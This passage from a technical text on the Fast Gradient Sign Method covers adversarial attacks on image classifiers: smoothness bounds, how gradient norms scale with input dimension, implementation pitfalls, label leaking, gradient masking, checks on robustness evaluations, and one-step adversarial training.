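The new bound may still depend on the dimension d, because L∞ may depend on it. Comparing the norms shows that L∞ lies between L and Ld. The new bound is the same as the old one when L∞ equals Ld, and better when L∞ is smaller. In the CIFAR-10 case, Ld is 1,536. If L∞ were 300, the guaranteed rise at 16/255 would be 1.92 instead of −0.51.

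Another version gives each component of the input its own constant lᵢ and assumes that the error of the linear approximation is at most ½Σᵢlᵢδᵢ². For a sign step, this bound equals (ε²/2)·Σᵢlᵢ. Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, state both this assumption and the ℓ∞ one as two-sided bounds, so each gives a lower bound on the increase in loss. They also show that the per-component assumption implies ℓ∞-smoothness with L∞ = Σᵢlᵢ. If every lᵢ equals L, the sum is Ld. If the loss is almost linear in most pixels, the sum can be far smaller.

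The value of L∞ depends on how the curvature lines up with the pixels. Suppose the loss curves in only one direction, a unit vector u, with curvature λ. Then L = λ for every u, but L∞ = λ‖u‖₁², which is λ if u points along a single pixel and λd if it spreads evenly over all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found only a few large eigenvalues among the 3,072 of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Even so, one strongly curved direction that spreads over the whole image is enough to bring back the factor d. Computing L∞ from a Hessian is also hard because, as Balles and colleagues note, the matrix norm involved is NP-hard to compute, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known.

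### Gradient norms in networks of different input size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how ‖g‖₁ grows with d in a network at the start of training. A single neuron is enough to explain the main idea. Initialisation schemes usually give its d incoming weights a variance proportional to 1/d, so that its output has about the same spread for any number of inputs. A typical weight then has magnitude of order 1/√d, and the d magnitudes sum to order √d. The first-order gain therefore grows as ε√d.

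This corrects the arithmetic of the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues held the mean weight magnitude m fixed, but standard initialisation makes it shrink as the number of input dimensions grows, so the attack's effect still grows with dimension, but more slowly than they calculated.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. In these networks, the Euclidean length of each logit's gradient does not depend on d, so they resemble the case with a fixed ‖g‖₂. The proof assumes that the weights are random with the usual variance and independent between layers, and that the ReLUs switch off half of their inputs independently of the weights. It does not cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections break the assumption about variance.

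To test whether the growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters, using different strengths of PGD training. From the smallest images to the largest, d increases 64-fold, so the theory predicts an eightfold increase in ‖g‖₁. After training, the average ‖g‖₁ grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable, though their clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger PGD training reduced the growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

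Tanay and Griffin had also enlarged images without adding information, and their linear SVMs needed nearly the same change per pixel at both sizes. The two results may differ because a network can keep random differences between its initial weights, whereas regularisation in an SVM removes them. Copies of a pixel always have equal values, so their weights in a fully connected first layer receive equal updates. The initial differences between those weights therefore survive training, and an attacker can exploit them by moving the copies in different directions. This explanation is only a conjecture, since the networks in the experiment were convolutional, but it fits another finding from the experiment. During training, gradient norms fell on training images but rose on test images, and this discrepancy also grew with √d.

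Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found an almost one-to-one relation between the average gradient norm and vulnerability across several training methods. They conclude that first-order effects account for much of the vulnerability. But their budgets were very small. One set of experiments used 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 levels out of 255, and the experiments on enlarged images used only 0.08%, or a fifth of a level. The customary ε of 8/255 is about six times the 0.5% budget, and the ratio of the error term to the gain rises with ε. The evidence therefore does not establish how well the linear approximation works at 8/255.

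### Proofs for random and lazily trained networks

If ‖g‖₂ stays fixed and L does too, the guarantee gets worse as d grows. In wide random networks, though, L shrinks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analyse a network with one hidden layer and random weights, whose output f(x) is a single number. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. For inputs of Euclidean length √d, which means components of typical size 1, they show that with high probability:

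- the output f(x) has a magnitude of order 1;
- its gradient has a Euclidean length of order 1;
- if the activation function is smooth, the largest curvature is of order 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

To change the prediction, an attacker has to move the output by an amount of order 1. A step of constant length along the gradient is enough, and the gradient hardly changes over that distance. The input is about √d times longer than the step, so the step becomes tiny relative to the input as d grows.

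Their key lemma integrates the gradient along the step, as in the proof above. It uses no smoothness constant. If the predicted first-order change in the output is η, the true change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length of the starting point. The lemma therefore also works for ReLUs, whose gradients jump, as long as the jumps are small compared with the whole gradient.

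These theorems concern a step proportional to the gradient, while FGSM uses the gradient's signs, but the difference matters little here. Apart from one direction, the gradient of such a network has the distribution of a random Gaussian vector, for which ‖g‖₁ is about 0.80·√d·‖g‖₂. A sign step must therefore be about 25% longer than a gradient step for the same first-order gain. Bubeck and colleagues control the gradient in every direction out to the required distance, so the argument extends to the sign step with a larger constant. As d grows, the required budget ε falls as 1/√d. At that budget, the gain stays constant and, for smooth activations, the error term tends to zero.

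Bubeck and colleagues needed a width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) later extended the result to networks with several layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function that practitioners use. They prove approximate linearity only along the gradient, not in a whole neighbourhood, which is enough for the gradient step but not enough to extend the result to sign steps.

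Untrained networks don't make useful predictions, so Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where the network is so wide that it can fit the data while each neuron's weights hardly move from their random starting values. Some of these networks provably classify new data well. For inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, Wang and colleagues prove that a gradient step of length of order 1/√d still flips the prediction. With high probability, at least 90% of inputs have an adversarial example at about that distance. The result holds for any training algorithm, including adversarial training, as long as the weights stay close to their starting values.

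The theorem is about very large dimensions. It requires a hidden layer with at least d^2.4 neurons and at most C·exp(d^0.24), where C is an unspecified constant. For d = 3,072, the lower limit is about 230 million neurons. With C = 1, the upper limit is about 960, so no width qualifies until d reaches about three million. The paper's experiments are more informative about ordinary sizes. A perturbation of order 1/√d was enough to fool trained two-layer networks, but robust accuracy improved as the weights moved further from their starting values. Deep networks in practical use may well leave the lazy regime, in which case the proof does not apply to them.

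### A negative bound beside a successful attack

Logistic regression shows how far the smoothness bound can be from the actual increase in loss. In this example, the input is a digit with 784 pixels, every weight is 0.05, and the margin is 3, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.953. The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.1.

The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 39.2. At this margin the input gradient is 0.0474 times the weight vector, up to sign, so ‖g‖₁ = 1.86 and the first-order gain is 0.186. The curvature of softplus is at most 1/4, so L = ‖w‖₂²/4 = 0.49. The error term is 0.245 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.92. The lower bound on the change in loss is therefore 0.186 − 1.92 = −1.73, which does not guarantee that the loss rises.

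The attack in fact succeeds, lowering the margin by exactly 3.92, from 3 to −0.92, by the closed form for logistic regression. The loss rises by 1.21, from 0.05 to 1.26, and the probability of the correct class drops to 0.285. The rise in loss is more than six times the first-order gain, whereas the bound allows the loss to fall by a large amount. Using L∞ does not tighten the bound, because the weights are spread evenly over the pixels, which makes L∞ equal to Ld.

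The bound fails here because L measures the size of the curvature and ignores its direction. Softplus is convex, meaning that it only ever curves upwards, and so the loss is convex in x. A convex function never drops below its tangent:

J(x + δ) ≥ J(x) + g·δ = J(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

If the loss is convex in x, one step raises it by at least the full first-order gain, whatever the values of L and d, because curvature can only add to that gain. This applies to a linear classifier with any number of classes, since its cross-entropy loss is convex in x.

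So only negative curvature along the step can reduce the gain. If the curvature along the step is never below −μ, for some μ ≥ 0, we can replace L with μ in the lower bound. In logistic regression, μ is zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a quadratic approximation of the loss to show how upward curvature helps the attacker. Suppose the gradient has length 1, the loss must rise by 1 to change the prediction, and the gradient points along the most curved direction. The attacker then has to move a distance of 1 if there is no curvature, but only 0.62 if the curvature is 2.

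Applying the bound to the margin instead of the loss also gives a useful answer. In logistic regression the margin is linear, so its smoothness constant is zero and the bound gives the exact fall of 3.92. With more than two classes, the sign step for the loss may not be the best step for reducing any single margin.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The input gradient of a ReLU network therefore jumps at the border between two linear regions, and since the change happens over no distance at all, no finite L can cover it. The proof survives if we allow for jumps separately. If, on top of the smooth change, the gradient can jump by a total of at most c along the step, the guarantee becomes

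J(x + δ) ≥ J(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − cε√d − (L/2)ε²d.

Convexity gives a sharper result. The logits are linear within each region, so the loss is convex there, as *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (2016) points out. Negative curvature can therefore come only from the borders between regions. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) likewise tests for convexity by looking at points where a single neuron switches on or off. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes that networks with convolutions, skip connections, and average or max pooling are also piecewise linear.

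At such a point, the slope along the step falls if raising that neuron's output would lower the loss. This is so whether the neuron switches on or off. If the slope falls by c₁ at a fraction t₁ of the way along the step, by c₂ at t₂, and so on, then

J(x + δ) ≥ J(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − Σₖ (1 − tₖ)cₖ.

A kink where the slope falls reduces the rise more if it comes early, because more of the path remains. With a first-order gain of 1.25, a fall of 0.5 in the slope one fifth of the way along reduces the rise by 0.40, leaving at least 0.85. The same fall nine tenths of the way along reduces it by 0.05. Kinks where the slope increases do not appear in the sum, so the hundreds of crossings that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted do not by themselves imply a weak attack.

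### Using the bound in practice

Evaluators rarely know L. In networks with smooth activations, it depends partly on the activation function. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the input Hessian of a two-layer network depends directly on the activation's second derivative. Researchers have also derived upper bounds on the Hessian's norm for whole networks, including one described in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020). A bound that holds for all inputs may be much larger than the curvature along any one step, which would weaken the guarantee.

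Measuring L by experiment gives only a lower bound, so an estimated L does not support a guarantee. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate curvature by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient a short, finite distance away, because the exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere. Each comparison shows that L is at least a certain size, but no finite number of comparisons can rule out a larger value.

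For a single image, the bound is unnecessary, because anyone who has computed g can find the actual rise in the loss with one more forward pass at x + δ. The bound is more useful for predicting how the attack's effect will change with the budget, the curvature or the image size.

Clipping to the valid pixel range changes both terms. If aᵢ is the distance that component i actually moves, between 0 and ε, the guaranteed rise is

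Σᵢ aᵢ|gᵢ| − (L/2)·Σᵢ aᵢ².

Clipping can reduce the gain below ε‖g‖₁, but it cannot lengthen the step, a fact that *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* also uses, so the original error term is still an upper bound. In the CIFAR-10 case at 8/255, suppose that a tenth of the components cannot move because they are already at 0 or 1, and that they account for half of ‖g‖₁. The gain then drops from 1.25 to 0.63 and the error term only from 0.76 to 0.68, so the lower bound on the rise in loss falls from 0.50 to −0.05. The loss after the clipped step is still within Lε²d of the loss at the best perturbation, because the clipped step solves the linear problem within the pixel limits. A random start also shortens the step on average, as *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves, which reduces the error term.

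A higher loss guarantees an error only if it exceeds log K, where K is the number of classes. Above that threshold, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, while the most probable class always has at least 1/K, so the model must be wrong. For ten classes the threshold is about 2.30. With the guaranteed rise of 0.50 at 8/255, an error is certain only if the loss was already above 1.80, where the correct class had a probability below 0.17.

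When the loss is between log 2 and log K, it does not determine whether the prediction is right. If the correct class has probability 0.30 and nine other classes share the rest equally, the loss is 1.20 and the prediction is right. If the correct class has probability 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.50, the prediction is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80.

The loss can rise while accuracy improves. In one of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' training runs, the cross-entropy on test images began to rise after about 40 epochs while the test error kept falling. They also note that multiplying all the weights by a constant can change the loss without changing any decision. Two models can therefore make identical predictions on every attacked image and still differ greatly in how much the attack raises their loss.

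## Running the attack and reading the result

FGSM takes about ten lines of code, but several easy mistakes weaken the attack without raising an error. Accuracy under attack may stay high because the model is robust or because a mistake weakened the attack, so an evaluator has to check the code before interpreting the accuracy.

### The procedure in order

In this pseudocode, the pixels of x run from 0 to 1, y is the correct label, and `normalise` applies whatever rescaling the network requires.

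```
put the model in evaluation mode
for each batch (x, y):
    z     = model(normalise(x))              # logits
    loss  = sum of cross_entropy(z, y)
    g     = gradient of loss with respect to x
    x_adv = clip(x + eps * sign(g), 0, 1)
    z_adv = model(normalise(x_adv))
    record whether argmax(z) = y and whether argmax(z_adv) = y
    check that no pixel moved by more than eps
```

Evaluation mode is necessary because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off a new random set of units on every forward pass, so the attack would take its gradient from one network and test the image on another. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, uses the current batch's statistics during training, so each prediction would depend on the other images in the batch.

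In evaluation mode, each image's loss depends only on its own pixels, so one backward pass through the summed loss gives every image its own gradient. Averaging the loss instead of summing it divides the gradients in g by the batch size but doesn't change their signs. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored one, so code that reuses x for several attacks must clear the stored gradient between attacks.

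Without clipping, the attack can produce pixel values that no image file could hold, and the result overstates its success. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, clips only if the user supplies the limits, so this step is easy to overlook. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1. Clipping makes a large difference on MNIST because it cancels every change that would push one of these pixels out of range.

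Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial, runs the attack on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The accuracies give a sense of what a working attack does to an undefended model:

| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.12% | 96.05% | 87.43% | 71.08% | 48.59% | 27.18% | 14.11% |

The run at ε = 0 tests the code, because it must reproduce the clean accuracy exactly. An attack can push accuracy below the 10% that random guessing would achieve, even to zero.

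### Pixel units and normalised units

Most networks receive normalised inputs, u = (x − mean)/std, so a change of ε in pixel units is a change of ε/std in normalised units. For MNIST, Inkawhich uses a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so a budget of 0.3 in pixel units becomes 0.3/0.3081 = 0.974.

Code that adds 0.3 directly to u changes each pixel by only 0.3 × 0.3081 = 0.092, less than a third of the intended budget. Judging by the table, this mistake would leave the network's accuracy near 88% instead of 14%.

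The clipping limits also need to be converted to normalised units, where pixel values of 0 and 1 become −0.424 and 2.821. If the code clips u to [0, 1] instead, black pixels become 0.131 and white pixels become 0.439 on the original scale. The white pixels then move by 0.561, nearly twice the budget, so the attack looks stronger than it is.

Colour images usually have a separate standard deviation for each channel, so one ε in pixel units becomes three different step sizes in normalised units. The pseudocode avoids this conversion by including normalisation in the model. Inkawhich instead takes the gradient with respect to u, undoes the normalisation, and then steps, clips and normalises again. This also works because the two gradients differ only by division by a positive standard deviation, which leaves the signs unchanged. Using the gradient with respect to u for an ℓ2 step would give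 the wrong direction if the standard deviations were unequal.

### The choice of label

Standard FGSM computes the loss with the true label, while CleverHans uses the model's own prediction if the user gives no label. Both labels produce the same perturbation when the model classifies the original image correctly. If the model misclassifies the image, using the true label pushes it further from the correct class, while using the predicted label pushes it away from a wrong class and may correct the prediction.

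Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also step towards the class that the model considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, y_LL))

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen label. Code that keeps the plus sign moves the image away from a class to which the model already assigned a low probability. The target class can also be chosen at random, but *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) notes that on ImageNet this may only change the prediction from one breed of dog to another.

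### Zero gradients and missing signs

When a model is so confident that its input gradient rounds to zero, FGSM returns the image unchanged, and the evaluation counts this as a successful defense. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) credits Carlini and Wagner with noticing that vanishing cross-entropy gradients can make attacks fail.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient fails in two stages. Once the correct logit leads its nearest rival by about 17, the computed p(y) is exactly 1 and the correct logit stops contributing to the gradient. The step is then still chosen to raise the wrong logits, but not to lower the correct one. At a lead of around 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes also round to zero, and g becomes zero.

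An evaluator can detect the later stage by counting the images whose gradient is entirely zero. Dividing the logits by a constant such as 10 before computing the loss often restores the gradient, and it cannot change any prediction. Stepping towards the least likely class, y_LL, also helps, because the correct class then has a weight close to 1 in the formula for the gradient, which keeps the gradient large even if the model is certain.

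Leaving out the sign function gives a different attack. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, print the formula this way under the heading "Fast Gradient Sign Method":

x′ = x + ε · ∇J(x)

The library's source code, by contrast, describes FGSM as the ℓ∞ version of the attack and uses that norm by default. The printed formula gives a step whose size depends on the gradient. In the worked CIFAR-10 case, with ‖g‖₁ = 40 over 3,072 components, an ε of 8/255 would change the average component by about a tenth of a pixel level instead of eight levels. Where a component of g is larger than 1, the change would exceed ε.

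Akhtar and Mian list the signed formula next to two legitimate unsigned variants, which divide the gradient by its ℓ2 or its ℓ∞ norm. Dividing by the norm controls the step's size, but both variants are still weaker than the signed step for the same ε. On a CIFAR-10 image, the signed step is √3,072 ≈ 55 times as long as the ℓ2-normalised one. Kurakin and colleagues tried both variants for adversarial training on ImageNet, and the resulting networks had accuracies of 22.5% and 25.0% under a least-likely-class step of 16 levels. Training on that step itself gave an accuracy of more than 70%.

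### The 2014 error rates

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for undefended models when they introduced the method:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the budgets are not comparable with current ones. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 of 255 levels, eight times the budget now customary on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that each MNIST pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits easily. Their CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not raw pixel values, so each component moved by about a fifth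 of a standard deviation.

### Why resisting FGSM proves little

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed FGSM attack proves only that one point is harmless in a box of permitted perturbations with 2^d corners. FGSM accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The bound can be very loose, as with the CIFAR-10 network that kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD.

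*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises against using FGSM as the only attack, since its inventors never intended it as a strong test. It also warns that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness. Researchers still do both. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its primary gradient-based test and also trains its models on FGSM examples, after which the models resist FGSM better. However, it treats FGSM as only one component of a wider security score.

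Training a network on the same attack used to test it is a problem because the network can learn to do well on FGSM images without becoming robust. Experiments on ImageNet showed two ways this happens.

### Label leaking on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet using 50 machines. Each machine processed 32 images at a time and replaced 16 of them with one-step adversarial versions. A network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new ε between 0 and 16 levels for each image. They tested the network on the 50,000 validation images.

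When they used FGSM with the true label for both training and testing, the networks classified attacked images better than unaltered ones:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step to the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At 8 levels the attack raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, so it must have corrected the network's predictions on at least 12.1% of all images, more than half of those the network originally got wrong.

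Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial image when the attack uses the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack does not. They argue that a single step computed from the true label is a simple, predictable transformation, so the network learns to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label, and with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied.

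"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaks because the attack caused many more errors than that.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because its experiments produced the same rise in accuracy even when the attack did not use true labels. For a network trained by Kurakin and colleagues' method, the gradient at the attacked image pointed slightly against the gradient at the original when ε was between 1 and 3 levels. This suggests the slope of the loss reversed before the step ended, so the step may have lowered the loss. If so, changing the label does not fully fix the problem, and an evaluator should also compare the loss before and after the step.

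Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with the predicted label instead of the true one, but training with the predicted label worked badly. After 90,000 training steps, networks trained on predicted-label FGSM had 40.0% accuracy under FGSM at 16 levels, compared with 36.7% for an ordinary network. Training on steps towards the least likely class or a random class gave more than 72%, so Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely class for their main experiments.

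Even without leaking, the robustness did not extend to stronger attacks. The accuracies at 16 levels were:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on least-likely-class steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step to the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated steps to the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The iterative attacks took 20 steps of one level each. Adversarial training made almost no difference against them, and the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under iterated FGSM.

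Training on iterative examples did not help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suspected that it might need much larger models. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) later scaled PGD training to ImageNet with the same architecture, which at least shows that the computation was feasible with 53 machines.

Kurakin and colleagues still expected their network to have some protection against attackers who lacked its weights and had to work on a substitute, because the attacks that beat it rarely transferred between networks. Of the FGSM images that fooled one ordinary network, 47% to 59% also fooled another, compared with only 9% to 15% of the images made by iterated steps toward the least likely class.

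### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues tested that expectation on the same network and found it wrong. They attributed the failure to gradient masking, in which a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients no longer lead to them.

One-step training lowers the loss at a single point x′, which depends on the network's gradient. A network can achieve a low loss there by being robust to every perturbation within the budget, or by bending the loss so sharply around each image that the gradient leads to a harmless x′. Both minimise the training loss, which has no term that favours the robust solution.

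To see which solution the network had found, they compared the loss after one step with the loss that an iterative attack reached on 1,000 test images. On average, the one-step loss was 19% of the iterative loss for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. (The paper describes the one-step attack as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but by that wording a fall to 7% would mean the attack had improved.) The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient norm was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 compared with 0.10), so saturation did not cause the weaker one-step attack.

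If the gradient at x is misleading, a gradient from slightly further away may be better. They therefore designed an attack that takes a random step first:

x̃ = x + α · r, where each component of r is +1 or −1 at random

x′ = x̃ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x̃))

The total change stays within ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. On ImageNet, the attack used α = ε/2 and stepped towards the least likely class. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images, with ε = 16/256. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of the unaltered images.

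| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Having the weights makes the attack much stronger against the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network is fooled more often by images made on a different model than by images made on itself. The random step more than doubles the adversarially trained network's error rate and raises it more than two gradient steps do, so near the image this network's gradient was less useful to an attacker than a random direction.

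Images made on the trained network were also weaker against other models, fooling Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary Inception v3. The network had therefore learned to produce weak perturbations as well as to resist the ones it saw in training.

The same thing happened on MNIST at ε = 0.3. FGSM training reduced the ratio of one-step to iterative loss from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% in another. In a network that randomly dropped input pixels during training, the ratio fell from 25% to 8%. Starting the training attack from a random point did not make it strong enough either. A network trained this way kept more than 90% accuracy under the random-step attack but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

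Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds examples computed on other networks. Those networks have fixed weights, so training cannot distort their gradients. For one Inception v3 trained this way, the highest error rate over 20 transferred attacks was 34.0%, compared with 40.8% for the original adversarially trained network. Random-step and iterative attacks that used the network's own weights caused about as many errors as before. Good results on transferred images are therefore weak evidence that a network can resist an attacker who has its weights.

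### Checks before trusting the number

**Comparison with PGD and AutoAttack.** A multi-step attack that uses the weights should do at least as much damage as a single step with the same budget. If it does less, it has probably got stuck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists weaker performance by iterative attacks than by single-step ones as a sign of masked gradients, but a badly written attack loop can also cause it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) critiques a defence that fails after a one-line correction, and includes a reply from the defence's developers. They say that iterative attacks would have beaten single-step ones if the attacks had perturbed only images that the model still classified correctly. Further steps can push a misclassified image back into the right class, so the code should save any misclassified image it finds.

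AutoAttack adds other losses and a gradient-free search, which helps when cross-entropy gradients give PGD poor search directions. Running iterated FGSM as well as PGD adds little, because the two differ only in PGD's random start.

**Testing transferred examples.** If examples computed on another model cause more errors than the white-box attack, the white-box result is not reliable. Tramèr and colleagues used a separately trained model with a different architecture and found that this made the attack stronger against adversarially trained networks. The error rate on transferred images includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' comparisons, a second network misclassified 32% of images from the iterative least-likely-class attack, but only 13% of those that had succeeded against the first network transferred.

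It helps to run the attack at several values of ε. Under a strong attack, accuracy should fall steadily as ε grows and reach zero when ε is large enough to replace the whole image. Under FGSM it may not, even in an ordinary network, because a full-size step can overshoot. For example, Kurakin and colleagues' undefended network had 27.2% accuracy under a least-likely-class step of 8 levels and 29.5% under a step of 16. FGSM accuracy can rise and fall much more in a network whose training has collapsed.

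*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports these checks for one defence. Accuracy was 76.31% under PGD-1 and 43.65% under PGD-20, so a one-step result alone would have overstated robustness by more than 30 points. Accuracy on transferred PGD-20 examples was 59.17%, higher than under the white-box attack, as it should be. As the budget rose from 8 levels to 16, 32 and 64, PGD-20 accuracy fell from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%. The weakest check searched for adversarial examples among only 100 random points per image, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests 100,000 or more.

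Passing every check does not prove that a defence is robust. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) examined four defences whose robustness had been overestimated even though they showed none of the usual signs of masking. One term of the attack's loss dominated the gradient and sent the attack in a poor direction. Papernot and colleagues advise reporting the software version, every attack parameter and the preprocessing so that others can judge such results.

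**FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy is a warning sign of label leaking.** Inkawhich's code can't show this sign because it skips images that the model misclassifies before the attack and counts them as errors. This is correct for measuring robust accuracy, since leaving an image unchanged is within any perturbation budget, but the result can never exceed clean accuracy. To check for label leaking, an evaluator has to attack every image, including those the model already misclassifies, and count how many become correct.

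## Training on one-step examples and what it costs

Label leaking and gradient masking both appeared in networks trained on one-step examples. The training procedure adds one attack, computed with the current weights, to each iteration of ordinary training.

### One training iteration

```
for each batch (x, y):
    g     = gradient of J(θ, x, y) with respect to x
    delta = eps * sign(g)                # a constant from here on
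    x_adv = clip(x + delta, 0, 1)
    h     = gradient of J(θ, x_adv, y) with respect to θ
    θ     = θ − learning_rate * h
```

The first pass computes the perturbation and the second updates the weights. The perturbation is then out of date, so the next epoch computes a new one for the same image.

In PyTorch, the attack's backward pass also stores a gradient for every weight, unless the code computes only the input gradient. If the code doesn't clear these stored gradients before the second backward pass, the update uses the sum of the clean and adversarial gradients. Training then optimizes a different objective without raising an error.

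Because the network is now in training mode, we must also choose which batch normalisation statistics the attack uses. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that training accuracy became unreasonably high when the attack used the current batch's statistics, because the network could use information that batch normalisation had passed between images. Regrouping the images between the attack and the update prevented this. Using the running statistics for the attack, as in evaluation mode, avoids passing information between images.

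### Why the perturbation can stay fixed

The perturbation δ depends on the weights, so the full derivative of the loss on the perturbed image has two terms:

dJ/dθ = ∇θJ(θ, x + δ, y) + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓJ(θ, x + δ, y)

The procedure computes only the first term, which is enough because the second is zero wherever it exists. δ is ε times a vector of signs, and a small enough change in the weights flips none of them unless a component of g is exactly zero. Code that differentiates through the sign function computes the same update but uses more memory and time.

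The omission still means that gradient descent cannot anticipate how the attack will change with the weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the loss is 0.2 if one pixel moves up by ε and 1.0 if it moves down, but its slope at the original image is slightly positive. FGSM moves the pixel up, so the update aims to reduce the loss of 0.2. If that update makes the slope slightly negative, the next attack moves the pixel down and the loss jumps to about 1.0, an increase that the gradient used for the update did not account for.

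Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations that change smoothly with the weights, such as adding a scaled gradient without taking its sign. Training could then account for how the perturbation changes as the weights are updated. But the regularising effect was much weaker, perhaps because these examples were easier to classify.

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify holding the perturbation δ fixed when computing the weight gradient in PGD training. If a single δ maximises the loss within the permitted box, the gradient of that maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient computed with δ held fixed. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. ReLU networks have non-smooth losses and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on PGD examples still fell steadily in the group's experiments.

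FGSM satisfies the theorem's condition in logistic regression, where its step reaches the exact maximum of the loss within the allowed perturbations. In a deep network, the FGSM point is usually not the maximum, so an update that lowers the loss there may leave the worst-case loss unchanged or raise it. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) analyses one-step training as two nested optimisation problems and concludes that the discrete sign function makes strong theoretical guarantees unlikely.

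### The 2014 objective as a gradient penalty

Goodfellow and colleagues did not train on perturbed images alone. They minimised a mixture of the clean and the adversarial loss:

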